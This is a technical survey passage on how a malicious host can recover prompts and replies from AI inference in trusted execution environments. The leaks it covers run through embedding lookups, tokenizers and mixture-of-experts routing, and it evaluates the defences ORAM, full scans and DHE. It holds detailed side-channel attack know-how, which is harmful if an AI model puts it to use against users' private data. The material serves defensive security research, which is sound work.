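A TEE's host can make cleaner measurements than this observer, so replies from a TEE are probably at least as exposed. However, neither study demonstrates this in a TEE, and the evidence is stronger for prompts than for replies.

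### Embedding tables in language models

If the user's device handles both tokenization and detokenization, the server receives and returns only token numbers. It still has to fetch a row of the embedding table for every token of the prompt and the reply.

According to Umar and colleagues, a language model's embedding table typically has 768 to 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, each row takes up 1.5 KB to 16 KB. A row of 2,048 numbers is as big as a 4 KB page, so page faults alone could identify the token.

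Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, used embedding lookups to recover text on ordinary shared hardware, again with an unprivileged program that observed the cache. Noise complicated the recovery by removing some tokens from the record and adding others that the model had not processed. The prompt's tokens also appeared in scrambled order, because the model processes them all together.

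The second difficulty affects prompts but not replies, since the model generates a reply one token at a time. An observer of the embedding table may therefore learn which words a prompt contains but not their order, whereas the tokenizer's trace preserves the order. Even an unordered list of words can reveal a lot if it includes a person's name and a disease.

Moving the embedding table to a GPU may hide lookups from the host, but only if the GPU has its own memory. In Apple's chips, the main processor and the GPU share a cache, and *SLAC* (2026) describes how a program on the main processor can detect the GPU's embedding lookups. One of its tests looked for a sensitive word in a prompt, such as a disease name or stock symbol. To keep the task manageable, the test considered only the 3,000 most common tokens, which made up over 95% of the tokens in the test prompts.

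These results come from Apple hardware outside any TEE, and they do not carry over directly to a confidential H100, which keeps its memory and cache inside the GPU package. But they show that running the lookup on the GPU is not enough by itself to rule out a leak. Someone assessing a system also has to check which caches the GPU shares with the main processor.

### A small demonstration inside SGX

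Umar and colleagues observed embedding lookups inside a TEE. They wrote an embedding layer in C++ and ran it in an SGX enclave on an Intel Ice Lake server processor. A second program on another core measured the cache that all the cores share.

The table had 256 rows of 64 numbers each, a small to medium size for a recommendation model. A cache is divided into sets, and lines in the same set compete for space. The observer filled certain sets with its own data, let the enclave do its lookup, and then timed how long its data took to reread. When the enclave had fetched row 2, the set for row 2 was slower to read than the others because the enclave's access had pushed out some of the observer's data.

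The researchers checked 25 cache sets, which cover about a tenth of the table, and averaged ten measurements for each point in their results. They gave the observer the table's physical address and assumed it could tell when the lookup began. Both conditions are reasonable for a malicious host, which allocates the memory and can see when a program calls the enclave.

The demonstration shows that an observer can tell rows apart on real SGX hardware despite the encryption, but it provides little evidence of how reliably an observer could do so in practice. The published result shows a single row and includes no error rate over many lookups. Averaging also made the task easier than it would be in practice, where a user may send a request only once. An observer of a real recommendation model would have to follow dozens of lookups in quick succession, some in tables with millions of rows.

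Umar and colleagues argue that a host could attack larger tables by combining page faults with cache timing, though they did not test this. In their table, a row is 256 bytes if each number takes four bytes, so a page holds 16 rows and a page fault alone would narrow 256 possibilities to 16. The TDX experiment makes their argument more convincing because it used the same combination to identify entries in a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens from a single observation.

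### What recommendation lookups reveal

A recommendation model predicts whether a user will click on or buy an item. Much of its input consists of categories, such as the user's age group and the brands they recently bought, and each kind of category has its own embedding table. The tables can grow to terabytes and often do not fit in a GPU's memory, so operators keep them in main memory, where the host can observe the lookups.

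Some of these tables are tiny, and their rows have obvious meanings. In a public dataset from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, the gender table has two rows, 0 for male and 1 for female. *LAORAM* (2021) gives the example of a table of film genres, where the row number reveals what a person likes to watch, and adds that the same applies to political affiliation.

*Data Leakage via Access Patterns of Sparse Features* (Hashemi, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) studied how much a set of row numbers reveals about a person. It analysed public datasets, mainly Taobao's, rather than a running system. Because it assumed that the observer already knew every row number, its results don't show how easily a host can obtain them.

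**Profiles.** The Taobao data describe 1.14 million users by features such as gender, age group, spending level and city size. Only 1,120 of about 2.1 million possible combinations of these features occur. Fifty-six users have a unique combination, and 1,104 users, about one in a thousand, are in groups of ten or fewer. Profile features alone therefore don't distinguish most users from many others.

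**Recent purchases** identify people much better. Hashemi and colleagues picked a random user at a random moment 200,000 times. In 98% of cases, no other user had the same two most recent purchases at that moment. An observer could therefore use these purchases to link a person's requests. When the researchers linked requests that showed the same two purchases within about 11 days, they found essentially all the requests that belonged together, and about 98% of the links were correct.

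If one of the linked requests reveals who the user is, the observer can attribute the others to the same person, although linking alone does not identify the user.

A user who leaves out their age or gender may still reveal it through what they look at. For 41% of brands, all recorded activity came from users of one gender, and for 24% it came from users in one age group.

These percentages probably overstate the risk to a typical user, because they count every brand equally even though activity on the site is very uneven. The dataset has 379,353 brands, but by the researchers' measure a brand lookup carries only 9.9 bits of information, about as much as if there were 1,000 equally popular brands. Many brands must therefore have few visitors, and if a brand has only three, they can easily all be the same gender. The study does not report the share of users whose gender an observer could infer,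 which would be a more useful figure.

### Why giving rows new numbers does not hide them

Recommendation systems often hash category numbers to save memory, so that several brands share one row. Hashemi and colleagues found that this hides very little about which brand was looked up. When they shrank the brand table to a tenth of its size, the information in each lookup fell only from 9.91 bits to 9.28. A few popular brands account for most lookups, so when one of them shares a row with several obscure brands, the popular one is nearly always the right guess.

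A secret hash does not prevent the leak, because the frequency of lookups reveals the mapping. If electronics is the most popular category on a site, the most accessed row probably stands for electronics. The researchers first tested a simple hash that shifts every number by a secret amount. They worked out the shift from the frequencies alone. Their first guess at the original value was then right for about 62% of the Taobao lookups, and the right value was among their first ten guesses for about 94%.

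They then assigned about 12,000 categories to rows at random and kept the assignment secret. Matching rows to categories by popularity identified 23% of lookups. People also tend to buy certain things one after another, so pairs of rows appear together at recognizable rates. Using these rates as well as popularity identified up to 94% of lookups when the hashed table was 80% as large as the original. Accuracy was lower for smaller tables, which merge more categories, and for the much larger set of brands.

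A secret hash and a tokenizer's random seed both give each item an unpredictable but fixed address, so an observer who watches for long enough can learn which item is at each address. To hide lookups, a program has to keep moving the items, read the whole table every time, or compute the vector without a table.

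## Hiding table lookups: full scans, oblivious RAM and computed embeddings

A full scan hides a lookup by reading every row of the table. An oblivious RAM (ORAM) reads only part of the table but keeps moving the rows to random places. Deep Hash Embedding (DHE) has no table and computes the embedding vector with hash functions and a small neural network. All three can hide the lookup from a host that sees every cache line accessed, so the choice between them depends mostly on their overhead.

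### Choosing a method

The cheapest method depends on the size of the table, the number of lookups the program makes at once (the batch size) and the available memory. A service can choose as follows:

1. Check whether the lookup can happen where the host cannot watch, such as on the user's device or in a confidential GPU's own memory.
2. If the table has no more than a few thousand rows, use a full scan.
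3. If the table is larger, the program makes many lookups at once and the service can retrain the model, use DHE.
4. If the service cannot retrain the model, or the program makes lookups one at a time, use Circuit ORAM. This takes roughly three times as much memory as the table.
5. Time the best candidates on the real machine, because the number of processor threads also affects which one is faster.

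DHE works only for embedding tables, where a slightly different vector does little harm if the rest of the model has adapted to it. A tokenizer's tables have to return exact entries, so they need a scan or an ORAM.

### Reading the whole table

A full scan goes through the rows in order and uses a conditional move to keep the one it needs:

```
result = 0
for i = 0 to rows - 1:
    flag   = (i == secret_row)
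    result = conditional_move(flag, table[i], result)
```

The loop has to run to the end, because stopping at the right row would reveal its position through the running time. The program also has to write to the result at every step. If it wrote only when the flag was 1, the time of that write would reveal the row.

Umar and colleagues implemented the scan inside SGX with AVX-512, a set of Intel instructions that process 16 four-byte numbers at once. One instruction uses the flag to select each number from either the new row or the old result, so the code needs no branch.

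The cost grows in proportion to the table. GPT-2 medium, a language model from 2019, has 50,257 rows of 1,024 four-byte numbers:

50,257 × 1,024 × 4 = 205,852,672 bytes

A scan therefore reads about 206 MB for each token, whereas an ordinary lookup reads 4,096 bytes. A prompt of 256 tokens requires 256 scans, which read about 53 GB in total. However, a table with 1,000 rows of 64 numbers takes up only 256 KB and fits in the processor's cache.

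### Path ORAM

An ORAM touches far less of the table. The scheme that Stefanov, van Dijk and colleagues introduced in *Path ORAM* (2012) has a trusted client that stores its data on an untrusted server. In a TEE, the client is the ORAM code and the server is ordinary memory, where the host can see addresses. The scheme has three parts:

- The tree holds the rows. Each node is a bucket with room for a few rows, usually four, and the program fills empty places with dummy rows.
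- The position map assigns each row to one leaf at the bottom of the tree. The row is always either in a bucket on the path from the root to that leaf or in the stash.
- The stash holds rows that do not currently fit in the tree.

Suppose the tree has eight leaves, numbered 0 to 7, and the program needs row 5.

1. The program looks up row 5 in the position map and finds leaf 3.
2. It picks a new leaf for row 5 at random, say leaf 6, and records it in the map.
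3. It reads every bucket on the path from the root to leaf 3 and puts the rows in the stash.
4. It takes row 5 from the stash and uses it.
5. It writes the same path back. It puts each row as deep as it can while keeping the row on the path to its own leaf. The paths to leaves 3 and 6 share only the root, so row 5 goes into the root bucket, or stays in the stash if that bucket is full.

The host sees the program read and rewrite the path to leaf 3. This reveals nothing about the row, because the program picked leaf 3 at random. If the program needs row 5 again, it reads the path to leaf 6, so the host cannot tell that both reads were for the same row.

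The guarantee applies to any two lookup sequences of the same length, so the host still learns how many lookups the program makes. Stefanov and colleagues also exclude the timing of requests from their analysis.

The stash has a fixed size, and the scheme fails if it overflows. For one choice of parameters, the chance that more than R rows remain in the stash after an access is provably at most 14 × 0.6002^R, which is less than one in 8 billion for R = 50.

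For the GPT-2 table, a tree with one leaf for each row, rounded up to a power of two, has 17 levels. With four rows per bucket, a path holds

17 × 4 = 68 rows, or 68 × 4,096 = 278,528 bytes.

The program reads the path and writes it back, which moves about 557 KB. A full scan reads about 370 times as much.

A tree of this size has room for about ten times as many rows as the table contains, but smaller trees also work. Stefanov and colleagues found that one level fewer was enough in their experiments. The memory that Umar and colleagues report for their GPT-2 tree implies about 15 levels.

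An ORAM also relies on encryption to hide which rows in a path have changed. Stefanov and colleagues assume that the client encrypts the data afresh at every write. The memory encryption in current TEEs is deterministic, so the same contents at the same address always produce the same encrypted bytes. If the host can see those bytes, as on some AMD systems, it may be able to tell which parts of a path did not change. An ORAM on such a system therefore needs extra protection.

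### Why Circuit ORAM suits a TEE better

Path ORAM assumes that nobody can watch the client use its position map and stash. This is reasonable when the client is a separate computer, but inside a TEE both structures are in memory that the host can observe. Kato and colleagues conclude that only the processor's registers count as trusted storage in SGX. If the ORAM code fetched row 5's entry directly from the position map, the host could identify the row from the address before the program reached the tree.

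The ORAM code therefore has to be oblivious too, which Qu and colleagues call double obliviousness. Umar and colleagues meet this requirement by scanning the position map and the stash in full for every lookup. When the map is too large to scan, they store it in a second, smaller ORAM, whose own position map is 16 times smaller than the first.

These scans make Path ORAM slow. It moves the whole path into the stash, then scans the stash again for each bucket it writes back. Umar and colleagues gave the stash 150 slots, so a path of 17 buckets requires at least 17 × 150 = 2,550 checks.

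*Circuit ORAM* (Wang, Chan and Shi, 2015) avoids most of this work. It takes only the requested row off the path. To put rows back, it determines which row can move where, using a small amount of information about each, and then moves them in a single pass. It processes two more paths per lookup, but its stash needs only 10 places. On an ordinary remote server, the extra paths would add network traffic. Inside a TEE, the smaller stash saves more time than the extra paths take. *O2N2* (2026) uses Circuit ORAM for the same reason in oblivious search over a database.

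Both schemes must process lookups one after another, because each lookup changes the tree, map and stash that the next one uses. They therefore gain little from large batches or more processor threads.

### Computing the vector instead

DHE computes the vector directly from the token or category number. *Learning to Embed Categorical Features without Embedding Tables for Recommendation* (2020) introduced it to save memory, and Umar and colleagues later proposed it as a defence. It has three steps:

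1. Put the number x through k different hash functions, y_i = ((a_i x + b_i) mod p_i) mod m. The constants a_i, b_i and p_i differ between functions, and m is 1,000,000.
2. Scale each result to a value between −1 and 1.
3. Feed the k values through several dense layers, which produce the vector.

For example, let p = 11 and m = 10. With a = 3 and b = 5, the number 7 hashes to (3 × 7 + 5) mod 11 = 4. With a = 5 and b = 1, it hashes to (5 × 7 + 1) mod 11 = 3. Scaling turns these hash values into −0.11 and −0.33. For the number 8, the same two functions give hash values of 7 and 8, which scale to 0.56 and 0.78. Real systems use a thousand or more hash functions so that each number has a distinctive code. The hash functions stay fixed, and training adjusts only the dense layers.

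The program reads the same constants for every x, then reads every weight in the same order, so x never determines an address. Between the layers, an activation function replaces negative values with zero. A branch would reveal which values were negative, so Umar and colleagues used an instruction that returns the larger of two values. The modulus can also leak information through timing, because integer division takes longer for some values on some processors. Their analysis does not cover this.

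The resources DHE needs depend on the size of the network, not the number of rows. For GPT-2 medium, Umar and colleagues used 2,048 hash functions and four dense layers, which works out to about 14.7 million weights, compared with 51.5 million numbers in the table. DHE also handles batches well because the processor can load a weight once and use it for every token in the batch.

### Results for recommendation models

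Umar and colleagues compared the methods inside SGX on an Intel server processor, using public ad-click records from the company Criteo. Their model for the larger dataset, Criteo Terabyte, has 26 embedding tables, the largest with about ten million rows. The times below are how long the whole model takes to process a batch of 32 requests on one thread.

| Method | Time (ms) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
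| Ordinary lookup, unprotected | 2.02 | 11,999 |
| Full scan | 44,996 | 11,999 |
| Path ORAM | 762 | 40,421 |
| Circuit ORAM | 39.9 | 40,421 |
| DHE, same network size for every table | 30.7 | 73.0 |
| DHE, smaller networks for smaller tables | 20.0 | 40.5 |
| Hybrid of full scan and DHE | 17.5 | 36.2 |

A full scan of every table takes 45 seconds, which is too slow to be practical. The hybrid takes 17.5 milliseconds, nearly nine times as long as the unprotected model but still fast enough for many recommendation services. It is more than twice as fast as Circuit ORAM, or about three times as fast with batches of 128 requests, and uses about a thousandth of the memory.

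DHE did not reduce accuracy. The model with tables and the model with DHE networks of varying size both predicted 80.96% of outcomes correctly.

DHE can be slower than an ORAM. On a smaller Criteo dataset, DHE with the same network size for every table took 29.4 ms, while Circuit ORAM took 23.9 ms. A network large enough for a table with millions of rows is needlessly slow for a table with a hundred. Shrinking the networks for smaller tables cut the time to 17.4 ms, and the hybrid cut it to 11.9 ms.

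### How the hybrid chooses

The hybrid scans small tables and uses DHE for large ones. Before deploying a model, its operators time both methods on tables of many sizes and record the size at which DHE becomes faster. They repeat this for each batch size and number of threads. At run time, the program compares each table's size with the threshold for the current batch size and number of threads.

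With batches of 32 requests, one thread and 64 numbers per row, the threshold is about 3,300 rows. It falls as batches grow, because DHE reuses its weights. It rises with the number of threads, because several threads can scan the same cached copy of a table. For Criteo Terabyte, a scan is always better for 11 of the 26 tables and DHE is always better for nine. For the other six, the better method depends on the settings.

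Switching between DHE and a table scan does not change the model's predictions. Umar and colleagues train the model with DHE for every feature, then run each small network on all its valid inputs and store the results in a table. The scan therefore returns the same vector that DHE would compute, and the service needs only one trained model.

A host that sees which method the program used learns nothing more about the user, because the switching rule depends only on the table size, the batch size and the number of threads, all of which the leakage contract already lists as public. If a service pads its batches to hide their true size, the rule has to use the padded size.

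Umar and colleagues also timed a set of 788 tables, some with 40 million rows. The table sizes come from data published by Meta, so this test is closer to a commercial system.

| Method | Time for embeddings (ms) | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lookup, unprotected | 52.1 | 910 GB |
| Circuit ORAM | 1,347 | about 3 TB |
| Hybrid | 560 | 1.2 GB |

These figures measure overhead, not accuracy. Meta's data does not record whether users clicked, so the researchers could not train a model on it. They assumed that networks of the size used for Criteo Terabyte would be accurate enough.

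### Results for GPT-2

Umar and colleagues replaced the embedding table of a language model, GPT-2 medium, with DHE and fine-tuned the model. They ran it inside SGX with 16 threads and a 256-token prompt. The times are again for the whole model, in milliseconds.

| Method | Prefill, one prompt | Each new token, one reply | Each new token, 12 replies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lookup, unprotected | 183.7 | 37.2 | 117.6 |
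| Full scan | 534.7 | 57.1 | 139.6 |
| Path ORAM | 3,355.5 | 51.5 | 268.7 |
| Circuit ORAM | 250.8 | 38.6 | 126.9 |
| DHE | 190.0 | 38.9 | 118.9 |

DHE added 6 ms to the prefill phase and Circuit ORAM added 67 ms, mainly because DHE computes all 256 vectors in one batch while the ORAM fetches them one by one.

For a single user, this has little effect on the total time, most of which goes into generating the reply. By these figures, a 128-token reply takes 5.17 seconds with DHE, 5.19 seconds with Circuit ORAM and 4.95 seconds with no protection. A service that handles one request at a time could therefore use Circuit ORAM and avoid retraining. With 12 requests at once, DHE adds about 2% to the total time and Circuit ORAM about 11%.

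The amount of data a method reads is a poor guide to its speed. A full scan reads hundreds of times more of the table than Path ORAM does, yet it processed the prompt six times faster. Processors read memory quickly when they read it in order, and 16 threads can share the 256 scans. The scan added 1.4 ms per token during prefill but 20 ms per token when generating a single reply, probably because one lookup occupies only one thread.

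Replacing the table with DHE slightly reduced the model's quality. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 14.6 to 15.0. Umar and colleagues had to fine-tune the entire model, not just the new embedding layer, to get this result. They did not test whether the difference affects the model's answers.

Circuit ORAM added 513.6 MB to the 1,353.5 MB GPT-2 model, and DHE added 56 MB. Both keep the original embedding table because GPT-2's last layer still uses it.

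A service can also use DHE for prompts and Circuit ORAM for replies. As with the hybrid for recommendation models, it would fill the ORAM with vectors computed by DHE so that both methods give the same vectors. The choice of method would depend on the phase and the number of tokens, so a service that hides the length of prompts would have to base the choice on the padded length.

### Whether DHE would work in a larger model

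Nobody has shown that DHE works in a frontier-scale language model. Umar and colleagues timed DHE for vectors of up to 8,192 numbers, but tested its quality in a language model only at 1,024, using GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters.

DHE may also lose its memory advantage in larger models. In the GPT-2 version, the hash count and the width of the inner layers are both twice the vector length d. The number of weights is then

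3 × (2d)² + 2d × d = 14d².

| Model | Numbers in the table | Weights in DHE |
|---|---|---|
| d = 1,024, 50,257 tokens | 51 million | 15 million |
| d = 8,192, 128,256 tokens | 1,051 million | 940 million |

At the larger size, DHE would need nearly as many weights as the table it replaces, but it would add only a little over 1% to the computation in a model with 70 billion parameters. A smaller network might be good enough, but someone would have to train one to find out. To protect a large existing model today, an operator can use Circuit ORAM, which has better evidence behind it than DHE, or keep the table in a confidential GPU's own memory.

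### Tokenizers

The simplest way to protect a tokenizer is to run it on the user's device. The server still has to protect its embedding lookups. It also has to check the token IDs it receives, because a modified app could send special tokens that ordinary text never produces. This approach does not cover services that handle text on the server, such as those that search the web for the user.

If the tokenizer stays on the server, its lookups have to be oblivious. Hornetz and colleagues stored Llama 3.2's vocabulary in an oblivious map, an ORAM-based structure that finds entries by their text. The map needs fixed-size keys. The longest token is 128 bytes. Smaller keys save memory but exclude longer tokens. A 32-byte limit excludes 3,976 tokens, but these made up only 0.0018% of the tokens in a collection of Wikipedia articles, while an 8-byte limit misses about 10%.

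On an ordinary desktop processor, the oblivious map was 52 to 369 times slower than a standard one. Each token still took only microseconds, so Hornetz and colleagues concluded that running the model would take most of the time for short prompts.

The delay is much more serious on a busy server. Lee and colleagues tested this design inside a TDX guest with an H100 GPU and prompts of 4,000 words. It completed about 0.85 requests per second, while the unprotected server completed 4.45. The Llama 3.1 tokenizer makes about 15 lookups for every token it produces, and all users share one ORAM that handles one lookup at a time. A more efficient version with Circuit ORAM still made the tokenizer 19 times slower. On average, users waited 3.1 times as long for the first token of a reply.

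### A faster oblivious tokenizer

OTRO, Lee and colleagues' tokenizer, uses an older scheme called square-root ORAM. The program stores the table and some dummy entries in a secret random order, and keeps recently used entries in a stash. For each lookup, it scans the stash, then reads the entry's place in the table or, if the entry was already in the stash, the next unused dummy. Either way, the host sees the program read one new, random-looking place in the table.

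After a set number of lookups, the dummies run out and the program has to shuffle the whole table again. The lookups alone made the tokenizer 3.6 times slower, and shuffling brought the slowdown to 114 times.

A tokenizer's tables never change, so OTRO can avoid the wait by keeping several copies, each in a different order, and shuffling used copies in the background while others handle lookups. For Llama 3.1, it keeps 29 copies, and each handles 16,000 lookups between shuffles, whereas a standard square-root ORAM would handle about 640. OTRO also splits long prompts into chunks, so the main processor can tokenize one chunk while the GPU processes the previous one.

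Lee and colleagues measured the time to the first token for four models:

- With prompts of 2,000 words, three of the models took 1.8 to 2.1 times as long as without protection, or about 260 ms.
- With prompts of 100,000 words, the same three models were 2.4% to 4.1% faster than without protection. This is probably because the ordinary tokenizer finishes the whole prompt before the GPU starts.
- The fourth model, Gemma 3 4B, took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long for prompts above 16,000 words. The GPU processes this small model's prompts so quickly that the shuffling cannot keep up.

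OTRO therefore works best with long prompts. A typical chat message is much shorter than 2,000 words, so it gains little from the overlap with the GPU, but the added delay is only a fraction of a second. The copies need 1.2 to 2.4 GB of extra memory.

Replies are easier to protect, because the detokenizer makes only one lookup every few tens of milliseconds. Lee and colleagues hide these lookups with Circuit ORAM and pad every entry to the length of the longest. This added less than 1% to the time per token and required 50 to 68 MB.

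### What an oblivious tokenizer can still reveal

The number of lookups depends on the text, so it can help an observer identify a prompt. Lee and colleagues calculated that, for a set of 20,000 known prompts, an observer who knew only a prompt's length in bytes would have about 46 candidates left on average. Also knowing the exact number of lookups would reduce this to about three. OTRO adds dummy lookups to round the number up to a multiple of 1,600, which removes nearly all of this extra information but does not hide the prompt's length.

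OTRO protects the table lookups but not the code that joins pieces of a word together. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this code may reveal the length of each word and the number of tokens in it, but they consider both already known from the length of the prompt. The prompt's length does not give the length of each word, however, and a sequence of word lengths could help an observer recognize a familiar sentence. Under a strict leakage contract, this counts as a leak. Lee and colleagues suggest fixing it with a fixed-size buffer and conditional updates but have not built this.

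Other features of a tokenizer can undo the protection. Many tokenizers cache words they have recently split, so a repeated word causes fewer lookups. Some models have a shortcut for words already in the vocabulary. Lee and colleagues turned both off and checked that the tokenizer still produced the same tokens without the shortcut.

### Training with known future lookups

Training an embedding table also reveals which rows the program uses. The program has the training examples in advance, and *LAORAM* uses this to make Path ORAM faster.

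Ordinary Path ORAM reads one path per lookup. *LAORAM* first scans the upcoming training examples and groups the rows they need in order of use. It assigns all the rows in a group to the same random leaf, so when training reaches that group, the program can fetch them all by reading one path. It then assigns each row to the leaf of the next group in which it will appear.

Grouping does not reveal the rows, because the program picks each group's leaf at random without regard to what the group contains. If there are N leaves, the chance that a row's next leaf is any particular one is

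Σ_i P(leaf of group i) × P(next group is i) = (1/N) × Σ_i P(next group is i) = 1/N.

The host therefore sees a series of random paths, as with ordinary Path ORAM.

The GPU runs the ORAM code and keeps the position map and stash in its own memory. *LAORAM* assumes that the host cannot observe this memory, so the code does not have to scan the whole map and stash for every lookup. The much larger tree stays in the main processor's memory.

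Large groups fill the stash quickly because all the rows in a group have to fit on one path. *LAORAM* reduces this problem with larger buckets near the root, where rows from many paths can go. In one example, the buckets shrink from ten places at the root to five at the leaves. If the stash still gets too full, the program reads and rewrites random paths to clear space.

*LAORAM* was about 5 times as fast as Path ORAM on a recommendation dataset and 5.4 times as fast on a language dataset. When no row repeated until the program had used all the others, the speed-up was only 1.55 times with groups of four and equal-sized buckets. The tests ran on ordinary hardware with a consumer GPU, not in a TEE, and measured only memory access, not the rest of training. A 1.2 GB table took up 20.3 GB of memory.

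The number of extra reads may also reveal roughly how repetitive the training data is. With groups of eight and equal-sized buckets, the program made 0.19 extra reads per lookup on the recommendation data and 1.19 on data without early repeats. The extra reads look like real ones, but a host operator who knows how many lookups to expect could estimate how many reads are extra. The security argument for *LAORAM* covers which paths the program reads, not how many. Making extra reads at a fixed rate would hide this difference but slow the program somewhat.

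DHE can also protect training, because it reads and updates the same weights in the same order for every example. Umar and colleagues expect it to be as secure during training as during inference, but they report its speed only for inference.

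## Mixture-of-experts routing: what it reveals and what hiding it costs

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model can leak its text even when the tokenizer and the embedding layer are oblivious, because it then chooses which weights to read for each token. This choice depends on the text, so it leaks in much the same way as a table lookup.

In each MoE layer, a router sends each token to k of n subnetworks, the experts. Let u be the token's vector and s_i the router's score for expert i. Under top-k routing, the model uses the set E of the k experts with the highest scores, gives each a weight

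g_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_{j in E} exp(s_j)

and computes

h = u + Σ_{i in E} g_i × expert_i(u).

The program does not read the other n − k experts, so these models take little computation for their size. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied several open MoE models, mainly DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which has 16.4 billion weights but uses only 2.8 billion for each token. Each of its MoE layers routes each token to six of 64 experts.

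An expert is much larger than a row of an embedding table. In DeepSeek-V2 Lite, an expert has 8.65 million weights, which at two bytes each take up 17.3 MB, or more than 4,200 pages. If the model runs on the main processor, a host could therefore use page faults alone to identify which experts the program read.

### Expert load and expert sequence

What an observer learns depends on the phase. Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, and routes each token of the prompt "my knee hurts today" to two of them.

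| Token | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| my | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| knee | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| hurts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| today | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Load | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

During prefill, the program usually gathers all of A's tokens and runs A on them together, then does the same for B, C and D. An observer who times the experts learns only the bottom row, the expert load. If S_{i,t} is 1 when token t goes to expert i and 0 otherwise, the load is

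L_i = Σ_t S_{i,t}.

An expert's load does not show which tokens went to it or in what order they came, so the same load can result from many different prompts.

During decoding, the observer sees the table one whole row at a time, in order. Ding and colleagues call this ordered series of rows the expert sequence, and it makes replies more exposed than prompts.

A host that sees memory addresses may also be able to recover the rows for prompts. To gather B's tokens, the program reads their vectors from a list, and the addresses show the tokens' positions in the prompt. Such a vector can be as large as a page, so page faults might be enough to reveal these positions. Ding and colleagues did not test this.

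### An upper bound on the information in a trace

A routing trace records the experts selected for each token at each layer. In *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) calculate how much information it could hold for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers and picks four of 32 experts in each. The number of possible selections in one layer is

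C(32, 4) = (32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 35,960.

A choice among 35,960 options carries at most log2(35,960) ≈ 15.13 bits. Over 24 layers, the bound is

24 × 15.13 ≈ 363 bits per token.

The model's vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, so identifying one takes at most 17.6 bits. The trace could in theory carry about 20 times that much information.

The bound is very loose. A layer reaches 15.13 bits only if all 35,960 selections are equally likely, and in practice some are more common than others. Nuriyev and Kulp estimated the information in each layer from real text, and their estimates add up to 206 bits. Even that total is too high, because it counts information shared between layers more than once, and the selections in the first seven layers are strongly related. Some of the information is also about the surrounding text, not the token itself. The bound shows that a trace could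 identify the text, but it would take an experiment to find out whether anyone can decode the trace.

### Recovering text from complete traces

Nuriyev and Kulp ran gpt-oss-20b on 100 million tokens of web text, in passages of 32 tokens, and recorded the experts it selected. They then trained two decoders to turn these records back into text and tested them on 10 million other tokens. One decoder takes a single token's selections as input, and the other, a transformer, takes the selections for all 32 tokens together.

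| Decoder | First guess correct | Correct token in first ten guesses |
|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | 63.1% | 84.3% |
| Whole passage | 91.2% | 94.8% |

The whole-passage decoder can use context. If a token's expert selections fit both "bank" and "shore", the neighbouring tokens usually show which is right. Judging a leak by how well single tokens can be told apart can therefore underestimate it, as the jump from 63.1% to 91.2% shows.

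The researchers also tested the decoder on noisy traces, replacing a fraction p of the selections with random experts to imitate a poor measurement or a defence. Accuracy fell as p rose, but the decoder still recovered some of the text. Each token has 4 × 24 = 96 selections, so 10% noise changes fewer than ten of them.

Nuriyev and Kulp got these results from traces recorded inside the model, not through a side channel. They also assumed that the observer sees all 24 layers and can train on the same kind of model. They did not measure accuracy with fewer layers, on other models or on texts of hundreds of tokens. Long replies may be harder to decode because a token's routing depends on all the text before it, and they trained the decoder on short passages with no preceding text.

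The traces list each prompt token's experts separately, but an observer who sees only expert loads would not have that information. The 91.2% figure is therefore a better guide to the risk for replies than for prompts, because a host could see the selections for replies token by token.

### Measuring routing through shared hardware

Ding and colleagues measured routing through side channels on an ordinary computer with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU. They built four channels, one for each combination of processor type and kind of trace.

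| Where the model ran | Trace | What gave it away | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main processor | Expert load | How long each expert kept the caches busy | Correlation 0.901 |
| Main processor | Expert sequence | Which experts' pages the model had brought back into memory | 99.2% of experts |
| GPU | Expert load | Number of threads, from performance counters | Correlation 0.993 |
| GPU | Expert sequence | Which address translations the GPU had recently used | 94.3% of experts |

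The last channel was the least accurate because neighbouring experts share a translation entry. If experts 60 and 62 both run, expert 61 can appear to have run as well.

The measurements slowed the model by 1.2% to 7.9%, which a user would be unlikely to notice.

**Prompts.** The most striking result is a 99.8% success rate for "prompt inference", on both the main processor and the GPU. The attack did not recover the prompt. It picked out which of 116 illnesses a synthetic health record mentioned, when the record followed a template that the observer already knew. The success rate depends heavily on the template, as tests on directly recorded loads show:

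| Prompts | DeepSeek-V2 Lite, 64 experts | Qwen1.5-MoE, 60 experts | TinyMixtral, 4 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, known template | 99.9% | 100% | 47.3% |
| Template not seen in training | 95.4% | 96.8% | 16.6% |
| Short free text | 56.5% | 74.4% | 9.5% |
| Long free text | 68.8% | 94.5% | 8.2% |

A random guess would be right 0.86% of the time, so even 56.5% is a serious leak. The observer also inferred other details from the loads. With DeepSeek-V2 Lite and short free text, it got the patient's gender right 81.1% of the time and blood type 45.7%, compared with 100% and 99.8% for a known template.

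TinyMixtral leaked the least. It routes each token to two of four experts in each of 12 layers, so by the formula above its trace holds at most 31 bits per token. The bound for DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which uses six of 64 experts in each of 26 layers, is about 680 bits. Using many small, specialized experts makes a model more efficient, but its routing then reveals more.

**Replies.** Ding and colleagues recovered 92.8% of reply tokens on the main processor and 82.5% on the GPU. With directly recorded sequences, the figure was 93.6%. Their decoder treated each token separately and was simpler than either of Nuriyev and Kulp's, but it had the advantage of training on the same collection of questions and answers that it was tested on. Accuracy on directly recorded sequences fell when the training data came from a different subject:

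| Decoder trained on | General replies | Medical replies | Financial replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 93.6% | 79.3% | 86.3% |
| Medical text | 67.8% | 91.5% | 73.4% |
| Financial text | 72.2% | 76.0% | 91.9% |
| All three | 92.6% | 91.7% | 91.4% |

The last row suggests that the drop offers little protection, because an observer can train on many subjects at once. Recording the training data for all three required running the model for 193 hours.

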